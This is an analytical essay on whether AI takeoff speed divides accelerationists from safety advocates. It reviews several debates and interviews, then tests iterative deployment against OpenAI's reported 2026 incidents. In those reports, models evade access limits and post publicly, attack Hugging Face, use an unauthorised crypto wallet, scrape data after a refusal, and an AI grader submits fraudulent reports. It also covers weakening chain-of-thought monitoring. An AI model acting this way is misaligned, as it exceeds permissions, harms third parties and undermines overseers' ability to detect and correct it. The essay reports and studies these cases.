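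The growth rate also undermines the timeline Hotz gave in the debate. He had argued that superintelligent AIs would use up easier sources of material, such as other planets, before they turned to people. At about 1 hour 18 minutes, Patel asked why they wouldn't kill him afterwards, and Hotz said the process would take roughly a thousand years and be a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky answered that exponential growth doesn't work that way.

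A rough calculation supports Yudkowsky. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, the asteroids and Jupiter's moons together weigh around 1.3 billion times as much, a factor of about 30 doublings. If the material in use grows in step with the economy, 30 doublings would take about 700 years at today's rate of one every 23 years, which is not far from Hotz's estimate. At one every two years, they would take about 60 years. Engineers might well run into physical limits long before that, but those limits would also stop the two-year doubling. Hotz's claim that the danger is distant assumes today's growth rate, while his claim that the future will be awesome assumes a much higher one.

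### The crux Hotz named afterwards

In his post, Hotz suggests two questions that might be at the heart of the disagreement, neither of which is takeoff speed. One is whether advanced AIs will be formal systems, whose behaviour can be proved from their code, or "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside today's models. The other is whether superintelligent AIs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He was glad to have found this second question because he considered it empirical.

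In that puzzle, two players each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or betray. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AIs would find a way to trust each other and cooperate. Hotz was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time could not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate by reading each other's source code and proving how the other will act. Hotz answered that nobody can prove such things about an inscrutable matrix, and that he would never show his source code to someone he was bargaining with. His two candidates are therefore closely related, since AIs that were formal systems could check one another's promises.

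Hotz had said about 1 hour 24 minutes into the debate that this was the whole crux. If AIs can't trust one another, he expected them to fight among themselves indefinitely, leaving room for people who have AIs of their own. Yudkowsky had compared people to planets and weaker, helpful AIs to moons. He compared the strongest AIs to suns acting together, each of which would outweigh any number of planets and moons.

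*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out an obvious weakness in Hotz's argument. AIs that can't cooperate with one another may still be unfriendly to people, and a long war between them could kill everyone living where they fight. They might also be much better than humans at making deals, even if they never reach an unbreakable one. Hotz would need to show that the fighting would spare people, and his reason for thinking so was largely that AIs could get material more easily elsewhere.

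Takeoff speed affects this dispute only indirectly. A gradual takeoff makes it likelier that there will be many AIs of similar strength, which Hotz's balance of power requires. But if those AIs can make a pact against humanity, they can do so as easily after fifty years of steady progress as after a week of rapid progress. Hotz could therefore be right about foom and still be wrong about whether AIs can make such a pact, the question he thought decisive.

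## How often is takeoff speed argued openly?

Hotz repeatedly brought up takeoff speed when he debated Yudkowsky, but he speaks only for himself. If takeoff speed is what divides the two camps, it should also come up when e/acc's founder, Guillaume Verdon, debates a safety advocate like Leahy. The two debated for nearly three hours in February 2024, but no chapter of the published recording is named after takeoff, timelines or self-improving AI.

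### Verdon against Leahy

ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) splits the debate into twenty chapters. The one called "AI discussion" lasts just over five minutes. Grouped by subject, the chapters between the opening and the closing remarks come out like this:

| Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Whether to ban dangerous technologies, and how much risk to accept | 34 |
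| Growth, values and morality | 38 |
| AI | 5 |
| War, weapons designs, and whether attackers or defenders gain | 21 |
| Leahy's proposals, institutions, regulation and competition | 49 |
| Existential risks and planning for the future | 9 |

Chapter titles are a crude measure. Leahy and Verdon were presumably thinking of AI for much of their 2024 argument about regulation, and the nine minutes on existential risk would have been a natural place to mention a sudden takeoff. The titles do reflect what an editor thought each part of the conversation was about. Leahy, a safety advocate, asked most of the questions for the first two hours, so he had a large part in choosing the subjects. He also remarked that he and Verdon understood the world in much the same way.

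The first half hour suggests why the question of takeoff speed could wait. The chapters run from "Should any tech be banned?" to leaded petrol and then to false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy and destroys everything in its path. Trial and error fails in both cases, because leaded petrol's harm took decades to show and nobody would survive a vacuum collapse to learn from it. Neither case involves AI. Only someone who accepts that some technologies should be banned has to decide whether AI is one of them, and takeoff speed would matter to that decision.

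The chapters on growth and values concern a disagreement that no forecast could settle. Verdon had explained his side to Fridman in December 2023, a few weeks before the debate. He thinks that physics favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing free energy (energy available to do work) and turning it into heat, and that life and civilisation are such arrangements. He concludes that a civilisation has to "grow or die", and he would measure its progress by the energy it uses. One of the debate's chapters is called "Is vs ought", after the philosophical objection that facts about what tends to happen do not establish what people should want. The strength of that objection does not depend on whether AI takes six months or sixty years to surpass people.

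Institutions and regulation took up the most time, and Leahy has since moved into that area. He ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI. On Beasley's podcast, he discussed laws that would limit the harm technology does.

Both men had opinions about AI itself. ML Street Talk also released interviews from the day of the debate, on topics including the future of AGI and whether AI systems could become autonomous.

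### "One big exponential"

Verdon gave Fridman his view on takeoff twice. About 42 minutes into their conversation, Fridman asked whether one company might make a great leap, keep the method secret and dominate the market. Verdon doubted there would be a fast takeoff. He said he did not expect a "hyperbolic singularity" and called AI progress "just one big exponential". As he described it, successful AI adds value to the economy, so people put more money, talent and intelligence into improving it, and the gains compound much as they did with computer chips.

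Suppose a quantity starts at size 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. On an exponential curve the growth rate stays constant, so the quantity doubles about every seven years and reaches 2.7 after ten. On a hyperbolic curve the growth rate rises in proportion to the size. The quantity doubles after five years, by which time it is growing at 20% a year. It reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9, and becomes infinite at ten. No physical quantity can become infinite, so every real process must leave the hyperbolic curve before then.

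Verdon made that point to Fridman later, when asked how far away the singularity was. He said growth could not become infinite in a finite time, because the speed of light and other physical limits would prevent it. This is almost certainly right, but few safety advocates' arguments depend on infinite growth. Exponential growth can be arbitrarily fast. If AI's abilities doubled every month, they would grow 4,096-fold in a year, which would be "one big exponential" and also a sudden takeoff by any definition. To rule that out, Verdon needs a claim about how long each doubling takes.

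He offered something closer to one in the same answer. He said people on the other side imagine that AI will reach human level and then quickly work out how to build nanobots. He had spent nearly ten years using AI to engineer matter and had found it much harder than they think. An AI has to learn how matter behaves from either experiments or very accurate simulations, and both take a lot of resources. He believes that learning enough about the world to control it requires some minimum amount of computation and energy. This is a claim about speed, though he gave no number of years.

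Earlier, Fridman had asked Verdon for his estimate of the chance that AI kills most people. Verdon refused to give one because he thinks the future is too chaotic for such a figure to mean anything. Instead, he asks people who expect disaster to lay out the chain of events and give a probability for each step. He often finds a step that is physically impossible or very unlikely, and the leap to nanobots seems to be the kind of step he has in mind. So his view of takeoff speed helps explain why he dismisses extinction, but his case for acceleration rests on growth, competition and fear of concentrated power.

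### What Verdon wanted instead of regulation

Fridman also asked about specific policies, reading out four recommendations from a paper on AI risk by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper called for independent auditors inside AI companies, a third of research budgets spent on safety, mandatory precautions when a model shows dangerous abilities, and legal liability for foreseeable harm.

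Verdon called the one-third share arbitrary and expected companies to spend whatever they needed to make their systems reliable. He thought auditing firms would appear without a law, since customers would want proof that a product worked. He accepted liability, saying that anyone who deploys an AI should answer for what it does, so buyers will avoid unreliable systems and the market will select for safe ones. But he opposed a close alliance between the government and the largest AI companies, which he thought could end in a cartel with "absolute power over the people".

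Verdon's trust in the market depends on gradual progress, although he did not say so, because customers can punish an unreliable AI only after a failure they notice and survive. He relied on the same assumption when Fridman raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon answered that people already do the selecting, because they run only the AIs that are useful to them, and compared this to turning wolves into dogs. Domesticating wolves took thousands of years, and no single wolf could have stopped it.

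Verdon's biggest worry also depends on takeoff speed. He told Fridman that one of the greatest existential risks was AI power in the hands of a very few, especially a few companies allied with a government. His remedy was open-source AI that stays close behind the leading companies, and how close it stays depends on how fast they are moving. If AI's abilities double once a year, a six-month lead makes a company's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its followers'. If they double every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. Verdon pointed out that rivals had caught up so far, and he cited Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral as evidence that OpenAI could not stay alone at the front. A sudden takeoff would be the most likely reason for rivals to stop catching up.

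It is less clear that a sudden takeoff would make him support slowing down. Someone who fears a monopoly more than a malfunction could just as well publish models sooner.

### Verdon in 2026

By 2026 Verdon spoke more strongly about AI's ability to improve itself and had not softened on policy. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him in Berkeley for a documentary called *Machine God*. Hsu is sympathetic to acceleration, but he put several of the safety advocates' arguments to Verdon, and the documentary makers added some of their own.

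Verdon called AI an exponential technology that produces other technologies and can improve both itself and people. He saw this as a reason not to stop, since nobody can estimate the benefits people would lose by stopping. A safety advocate might begin an argument for caution with the same description.

Verdon described slowing AI as killing variance, meaning that it narrows the range of things people try. Computer scientists distinguish exploiting a method that works from exploring others that might be better. Verdon thinks a free market explores well because many people search in different directions at once, and that his opponents prefer a predictable future. Hsu replied on their behalf that they would happily accept all the variance they could get if someone reduced the small chance of something terrible happening to humanity. Verdon said no one could make that trade, because great innovations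 also come from rare, extreme events.

Verdon's examples make this sound easier than it is. He compared accelerationists to people who put their savings in the stock market, and he praised San Francisco's start-up investors, who accept many failures for a few enormous successes. But investors can spread their money over a hundred companies, so one failure doesn't ruin the rest. Safety advocates worry about a failure that would kill everyone. Verdon disagrees with them about whether humanity can cut that risk without losing the benefits, but he asserted his answer without arguing for it.

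He then said "the greatest danger" was a huge gap in AI power between companies or countries. The stronger side could model the weaker one well enough to control it completely. He again proposed spreading AI widely, through open-source models and computers that people own themselves. He wants computing power to have an equivalent of the Second Amendment, which protects Americans' right to bear arms.

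Hsu suggested that speed also matters in competition between rivals. He and Verdon both expected that if only half the world slowed AI down, the faster half would dominate, which is roughly what Verdon means by his slogan "accelerate or die". This argument doesn't address how long people would have to fix a faulty AI. Hsu concluded that a slowdown would need something like a world government. Verdon thought that would lead to a single AI manipulating the whole population and democracy becoming an illusion, and said he would rather die than let that happen. Hotz had told Leahy nearly the same thing three years earlier.

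#### "Overnight"

Takeoff speed came up after the main interview, when John Greer, one of the film-makers, asked whether the people Verdon calls doomers deserved some credit, since their warnings had helped inspire the AI companies. Verdon agreed that they had helped inspire the companies, and added briefly that they had expected human-level AI to improve itself overnight. He thought they had not understood optimisation or the thermodynamic limits on computation. He then went back to discussing the companies.

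He had earlier told Hsu that the singularity was only a "coordinate singularity", a term from black hole physics. To a distant observer, the laws of physics seem to break down at the edge of a black hole, but this comes from how the observer measures, and a person falling in crosses the edge smoothly. Verdon thinks people make the same mistake when they measure all intelligence against human intelligence and see a break where machines pass us. He expects a series of further stages instead. Machines have yet to master ordinary physical movement, he said, and after that come biology and then matter at the quantum scale.

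The comparison is apt in a way he may not have intended. He called the edge of a black hole "the point of no return". A person who falls through it feels nothing unusual but can never come back out, and safety advocates fear something very similar from smooth progress.

Verdon also thinks AI progress may level off for a while without anyone ordering a pause, because people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power AI chips, and then restart with a new kind of computer. His company, Extropic, is trying to build that computer, and he talked about getting 10,000 times as much intelligence from each watt. Even though making new chips in bulk takes years, a plateau followed by a gain of that size would not look like one big exponential.

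#### Pausing

When Greer asked about a pause, Verdon said that even if America and China agreed to one, both would secretly carry on because the gains were too great. He rejected comparisons with nuclear weapons because, he said, they can only destroy, whereas better AI is the best defence against harmful AI. He said his views had moved away from complete decentralisation and that some regulation might eventually make sense, but he thought it best to have none "until we figure out" how the technology works. Leahy had given the same lack of understanding as a reason for limiting AI when he proposed his cap on training compute to Hotz.

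#### Reasons to leave speed alone

Verdon's comments in the interview may help explain why takeoff speed comes up so little in e/acc's arguments. He believes in "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can help to make itself true. He said that people who obsess over AI disaster are steering towards it, and that disaster would become less likely if they stopped thinking about it. Anyone who believes that has a reason to avoid thinking about how a sudden takeoff might unfold.

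He also said that when he started the Beff Jezos account, he took the position furthest from the prevailing one, whatever his own views, to create a second pole of opinion. He explained that long, careful posts get few readers, while he can send a hundred short ones in a day. He saves his more careful arguments for podcasts and long interviews. His posts are therefore poor evidence of what he thinks about takeoff, and a fair test has to use the long conversations, where he has raised the subject only briefly.

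### A safety advocate who would rather discuss something else

Safety advocates do not always want to talk about speed either. Liron Shapira, a programmer who hosts a show called *Doom Debates*, thinks AI will probably cause human extinction. He took questions and calls from his audience on 25 March 2026 in *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*. His producer asked whether the takeoff had begun, and Shapira answered that it obviously had. He said the coding tool Claude Code had made him 700% faster, as though seven of him worked at his company.

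A caller known as EJJ then argued that AIs would seldom seize power, because they would usually have easier ways to reach their goals. A robot sent for coffee could take over the world and ban cars to cross the road safely, but wearing a high-visibility vest would be quicker. Shapira conceded that coding agents had turned out to be useful without grabbing resources, and said he had changed his mind about this. He still expected a different kind of training to produce more aggressive systems, and thought that one escaping its limits would be enough. A nuclear explosion stops when the fuel is spent, he said, but he could think of nothing that would stop an AI from copying and improving itself. EJJ replied that people could restrict what an AI is able to explore, and that an AI improving itself might become very good at scoring well on its tests without becoming more capable in general.

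The two of them stayed close to the question of takeoff speed throughout, but neither asked how long any of this would take. Another caller that evening, Lee Cyrano, made a clear claim about pace. He expected superintelligence to arrive and then not matter for decades, and Shapira first responded by asking how that would work. The broadcast separately covered Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a moratorium on data centres.

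Shapira (2026) records a more formal event on 6 June, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, where audience members took turns challenging him. He opened by claiming that "godlike" AI would come soon. One challenger, Igor, argued that training it might need more electricity than the world has. Shapira said that the human brain runs on about 20 watts and that he expected AI to become much more efficient. When Igor said that this would not happen before 2032, Shapira replied that 2032 was soon enough for him.

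The next exchange came closer to discussing takeoff speed. A challenger, unnamed in the transcript, expected physical bottlenecks to rule out godlike AI within ten years, but was less sure about twenty because AI might improve itself. He or she also doubted that a superhuman programmer would lead to godlike AI "right away". Cotra thinks a similar step could take a year or less. Shapira replied that good forecasters are uncertain by five or ten years either way, and that he did not find it interesting to argue over a few years. He called the whole topic a warm-up and moved on to whether anyone could align a superintelligence.

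Takeoff speed came up again there, but only implicitly. A challenger called Slava argued that future AIs would work in large teams, like companies, and that people could monitor the messages between them. Shapira granted that such teams would be easier to inspect. But he feared something like a computer virus that spreads further than its author intended, and he did not believe anyone would stop it in time. That doubt is a claim about takeoff speed, though no one gave a figure.

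### Nine exchanges compared

The table below lists these conversations with others from 2023 to 2026. In each, an accelerationist or another opponent of slowing AI down faces a safety advocate or, in two cases, an interviewer who raised safety concerns. All are well known or long, and all have a published text, transcript or outline. They are not a random sample, and Verdon appears three times and Hotz and Shapira twice each. The table also omits some prominent cases, including Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay in defence of AI, the replies to it, and Leahy's debate with the open-source investor Joseph Jacks. It cannot show how often speed comes up in the dispute as a whole, most of which takes place in short posts.

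| Exchange | Who raised takeoff speed | Who treated it as decisive | Policy in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz and Leahy, debate, summer 2023 | Hotz | Nobody | A cap on training compute; open-source AI |
| Hotz and Yudkowsky, debate, August 2023 | Hotz | Hotz in part; Yudkowsky denied it | When to shut AI down |
| Belrose against supporters of a pause, essay, 2023 | Belrose | Belrose | A pause |
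| Verdon and Fridman, interview, December 2023 | Fridman, indirectly | Nobody | Audits, safety budgets, liability |
| Verdon and Leahy, debate, February 2024 | Unclear from the outline | Unclear from the outline | Bans on technology; regulation |
| Barnett and colleagues against Yudkowsky and Soares, essay and book, 2025 | Barnett and colleagues | Barnett and colleagues; Yudkowsky and Soares denied it | Halting AI development |
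| Shapira and EJJ, live call, March 2026 | Shapira, indirectly | Nobody | None |
| Shapira and challengers, live debate, June 2026 | An unnamed challenger | Nobody; Shapira set it aside | None |
| Verdon and Hsu, interview, 2026 | Verdon | Nobody | A pause; world government; regulation |

Takeoff speed came up in at least eight of the nine, but only Hotz, Belrose, and Barnett and his colleagues rested a conclusion on it, wholly or in part. All of them oppose a slowdown. None of the safety advocates relied on it. Yudkowsky twice said that his conclusion would hold even if takeoff were slow, and Shapira came closest to relying on speed when he described an AI whose growth nothing could stop.

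That counts against the idea that speed divides the camps, since on that idea safety advocates are afraid because they expect a sudden jump. The idea fits Cotra, who thinks the disagreement is mostly about pace, but she made her case on her blog and to a sympathetic interviewer. It is also a poor fit for Verdon, the founder of e/acc. He doubts a fast takeoff, but in his two long interviews he gave other reasons for wanting AI sooner.

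Observers have not always seen speed as the central disagreement in a debate either. In a comment on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, one reader thought the crux was how an AI could know that the source code another AI showed it was the code actually running. The reader mentioned rapid takeoff only in a list of other ideas they found dubious.

Debates do sometimes start from the size and strangeness of the change. Hoffman and Adams opened one on their podcast *Limitless*, with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the guests, by asking whether AI is a normal technology, perhaps comparable to the Industrial Revolution, or something unprecedented that could end in utopia or annihilation. That question makes it hard for either side to leave its assumptions about pace unstated. Asking whether any technology should be banned, as Leahy did with Verdon, lets both sides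 argue for hours without stating those assumptions.

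## Does building in small steps catch AI failures in time?

Iterative deployment means releasing AI in small steps, so that developers can find and fix faults before the next step. People who expect gradual progress usually mean something like this when they say there will be time to adjust, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made it official policy. Whether this works is easier to test than most claims about takeoff, because developers have done it for several years. In 2026 their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, failed often enough that we can see how quickly people notice.

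### Learning from jets

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2023 TIME interview. He imagined engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it and flying it across the ocean without testing it first. He thinks Yudkowsky pictures superintelligence arriving in much this way, and that nobody would be so stupid. Airliners became safe over decades of fine-tuning. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, he said, but it takes real expertise to design one that doesn't. That same year, TechSpot quoted him comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed.

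The comparison supports Barnett's view that a halt mostly interrupts learning, because nobody in 1930 could have listed a jet engine's faults in advance. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, written for OpenAI, Sheahan (2026) likewise argues that some AI failures appear only when the public starts using a model, however much developers test it.

LeCun's example has limits. The 1960 flight is foolish because nobody tested the plane before passengers boarded, and safety advocates want that kind of testing for AI. The example also assumes decades in which to learn, which LeCun could assume because he regarded today's language models as an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. To make such AI safe, he proposed building in objectives that the system could not violate "by construction", which sounds more like designing the safe version first than like trial and error.

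Marc Andreessen relied on iteration much less than his reputation suggests. In a June 2023 essay on the website of a16z, the investment firm he co-founded, he argued that AI would save the world. He trusted people to respond to misuse as it appeared: "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use." But he dismissed the idea that AI might kill everyone because, he argued, AI is mathematics and code and can no more have goals than a toaster can. If he is right, the speed of takeoff is irrelevant to extinction. He also asked those who fear extinction how anyone would know when "we are getting into a danger zone". He was trying to show that their position was untestable, but anyone who plans to learn from failures also needs to answer that question.

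A few months later Andreessen published a manifesto with a list of enemies, and Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that the list included "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle". Trial and error made flying safe partly because accident investigators, and regulators who can ground a type of aircraft, had the power to act on what went wrong.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes the fullest case for building in small steps. The company writes that it used to imagine AGI arriving in a single leap, so it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, as practice for that moment. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. According to the company, people thought releasing ChatGPT helped or harmed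 safety depending on whether they expected steady progress or leaps. This applies the speed explanation of the wider dispute to OpenAI's own critics.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) sums up this approach with the claim that "detection is more important than prevention". The approach therefore works only if developers detect faults early enough.

### Why Altman wanted AGI soon

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had defended small steps two years before, in a 2023 essay called "Planning for AGI and Beyond" on the website of OpenAI. He wanted the company to release weaker systems first in order to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. He then made a less obvious claim. AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought the safest of the four combinations was AGI soon followed by a slow takeoff. He believed that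 an early start would itself make the takeoff slower. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone is working on AGI.
2. If developers reach AGI early, training it will take a large share of all the computing power they can get. To scale it up much further, they will have to build more chip factories and power stations, which takes years.
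3. If they reach AGI late, the same system will need only a small share of the computing power that exists by then. They can scale it up at once, because there is a large compute overhang.
4. An early AGI therefore leads to a slower takeoff, which gives people more time to study powerful systems and adapt to them.

If the first AGI needs half the world's AI chips, its owner can at most double its computing power before new factories open. If the same system arrives ten years later, when the world has 16 times as much computing power (the growth Belrose expected for a fixed budget), it would need only one thirty-second of the total, and its owner could expand it 32-fold without new factories.

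Altman's conclusion also depends on the premise that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. This is plausible because researchers can then experiment on the dangerous systems themselves instead of guessing about them, and politicians tend to act after they see a problem. But research done beforehand also helps. Suppose an early start removes a year of preparation and lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to 18. If each correction takes four months, developers get four attempts instead of three, and at a 20% chance each, the chance of a fix rises from 49% to 59%. But if losing the year of research cuts each attempt's chance to 15%, the chance of a fix in four attempts is 48%, slightly below the 49% without the early start.

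Unlike an accelerationist, Altman called in the same essay for the leading companies to coordinate on slowing down "at critical junctures", and suggested that at some point they should limit how fast they increase the computing power used in training. He also promised to change plans if the dangers of releasing AI came to outweigh the benefits, but gave no threshold. His reasoning also seems to count against making more AI chips, because they enlarge any overhang, yet he later tried to raise money to produce them.

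### Would a later start be safer?

The simplest reply to Altman is that late AGI followed by a slow takeoff would be even better. People would have just as long to respond during the takeoff and many more years to prepare for it. Altman therefore has to explain why a late takeoff could not also be slow. One possible reason is the compute overhang, but governments could shrink it by limiting chip production as well as AI research. Altman also thought companies could cooperate more easily if AGI came soon, presumably because few of them were near the frontier then. That was doubtful even in 2023, since ChatGPT had just drawn OpenAI's rivals into a race.

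A more technical reply is that compute is only one kind of overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats AI's ability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, computing power per dollar, and ability per unit of computing power, which rises as software improves. Each has an overhang, a reserve that developers have not yet used. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If companies reach that level sooner by spending more, their software will be worse at that point, leaving a larger reserve of software improvements. AIs doing research could use up that reserve very quickly, because improving algorithms doesn't require building factories.

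Higher spending also raises the peak speed of takeoff in the model. A company that trains its AI on a bigger computer can afterwards run more copies of the AI on that computer, and in the model those copies do the research. When companies use up their spending reserve three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year, so ability, measured as equivalent computing power, multiplies by ten every week instead of every fifteen days.

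The post presents these numbers as illustrations in which only the relative change matters. Nearly all of that change comes from the assumption about extra copies, which by the post's own account may be greatly overestimated. Without the extra copies, the same increase in spending raises the peak only from 25.5 to 28. If AGI is far off, early spending makes no difference, because companies would have reached their spending limit before takeoff anyway. One reader objected that the model understates the benefit of fast spending, because the stock of chips a company could suddenly buy up doubles every couple of years and an early start gives that stock less time to grow. This is essentially Altman's point.

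Some of the model's results would please accelerationists. In the model, pausing software research makes the later takeoff faster, as Belrose feared. Open-source developers mostly can't afford enormous training runs, so they work on software and use up the most dangerous reserve, the untapped software improvements, early. Verdon wants open-source AI in order to spread power, but this gives even people who fear a sudden takeoff a reason to want it. In the model, at least, takeoff is both sooner and slower only if developers get there through better software rather than more money.

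### When nobody survives the crash

After LeCun's remarks on jets, the editors at TIME added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind aviation's safety record. Safety advocates could object to the analogy on the grounds that each crash killed some people but everyone else could learn from it. If people lost control of an AI much more capable than they are, there might be no one left in a position to learn from it.

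*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but representing only its author's views, criticizes OpenAI's policy on the grounds that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone, even if it would settle the question. It also disputes OpenAI's view that continuous progress is reassuring. OpenAI expresses that view on the same page where it predicts that AGI will start to transform the world within a few years, and that the result will probably differ more from today than today does from the 1500s. Such progress could be continuous and still leave very little time to learn from one system before the next arrives.

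OpenAI also hopes to use more capable AI to help solve alignment, but admits that this is unproven. MIRI replies that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe. If AI can cause a catastrophe before it can solve alignment, the plan fails.

People also disagree about whether developers should have to show that an AI system is safe before releasing it, or critics should have to show that it is dangerous. Responding to Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) observed that most people want companies to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but hardly anyone would want the same for a new restaurant menu. Iteration suits menus because a bad dish does limited harm and the kitchen can drop it the next day. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, thought the company treated AI too much like a menu. According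 to Fortune (2025), he argued that its statement leaned towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Gradualists such as Barnett argue that weaker systems will fail first and visibly, much as small planes crashed before anyone built a jumbo jet. They expect that if an AI is going to deceive its users or escape its limits, a clumsier one will try it earlier, and developers will learn from the attempt while the harm is small. OpenAI partly concedes that such lessons may not carry over, calling those from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Nobody can yet check whether they carry over to superintelligence. But people can already check whether weak systems fail visibly and whether developers notice and fix the faults before stronger systems arrive.

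### What developers caught in 2026

The best evidence for iteration is an episode that OpenAI described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Some of its staff had been using a new model that could work on one problem for very long stretches. They told it to report the results of one test only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but it got past the limits on its outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier, less persistent models had given up when they met such limits, and none of OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught the behaviour.

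OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When staff replayed the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught much more, and everything they missed was minor. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks. As LeCun would have hoped, people found the fault during a small trial and largely fixed it before the model reached more users.

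Even here, OpenAI could not fully undo the model's public post. It quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants in the contest it was meant for had already read it, and several later record-setting entries used the idea. This did no harm because the idea was a better way to train a small language model, but it would have mattered if the model had posted something dangerous.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. That same day, its staff linked suspicious activity they had noticed the day before to an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. The company later called it a "warning shot" and began publishing other cases in which its AI had acted without permission.

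### The nineteen cases

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 rogue AI incidents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. It was unaware of three of the four newest, all from June, until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, about 10 to 14 weeks later.

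In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. The AI grader scoring its work did not consistently mark such behaviour as wrong. Bengio has argued that such graders teach models to cheat, because cheating that the grader misses earns the same reward as honest work. This kind of fault gets worse with each round of training until somebody notices.

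OpenAI says it has since tightened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. The last change implies that some of those runs had not been monitored before. These are real improvements, and detection may also have become faster, since the most recent case happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. But in that case, one of the AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

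People outside OpenAI sometimes learned of failures later than the company did. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how outside researchers documented the activity in September, after OpenAI had reportedly known about it for weeks. The company said it had not announced the incident because it resembled others it had already shared. Later that month it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such cases. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour linked to its models. A company can repair its own systems once it notices a failure, but the people affected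 can't protect themselves until someone tells them.

Gradualists correctly predicted that agents would break rules while still too weak to do lasting damage, and that developers would learn from it. But correction was slower than they predicted. Most of the delay came before anyone started on a repair, because noticing the problem took 10 to 14 weeks. Four months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a correction cycle in 2026, which would leave time for one attempt in a six-month takeoff. Repairs since then may have shortened the cycle, but a single case from October is weak evidence of that.

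The 19 cases also cannot show how many failures nobody caught. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that draws mostly on what companies have published, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its own models. It says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. Companies therefore disclose them by choice, whereas airlines must report crashes.

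Later failures may be harder to catch. In the hospital data case, people could see the model's doubts because it had written them in its chain of thought. But Fortune reported that when OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model that autumn, it found a substantial decline in how much people could learn about misbehaviour from the chain of thought. If that decline continues, more faults may go unnoticed, and the gradualist's case for small steps depends on people being able to see them.

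## Do physical limits rule out a sudden takeoff?

Building in small steps protects people only if developers have time to notice faults between steps. Many gradualists think the steps will come slowly regardless of how closely anyone watches, because even a very intelligent machine has to work in the physical world. The day after he debated Yudkowsky, Hotz wrote on his blog, "Search and optimization are not magic, they are just hard."

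People who say that intelligence isn't magic may mean that energy and chips are limited, that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, or that some problems are too hard for any mind. These claims need separate testing. A chip shortage, for example, would hold up both an AI that writes software and one that designs drugs, but slow experiments would mostly hold up drug development.

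### The energy cost of thinking

The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961, is the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain running exactly at the limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Reversible computers, which never erase information, would avoid the limit, but Hotz wrote that it was unclear whether they would succeed.

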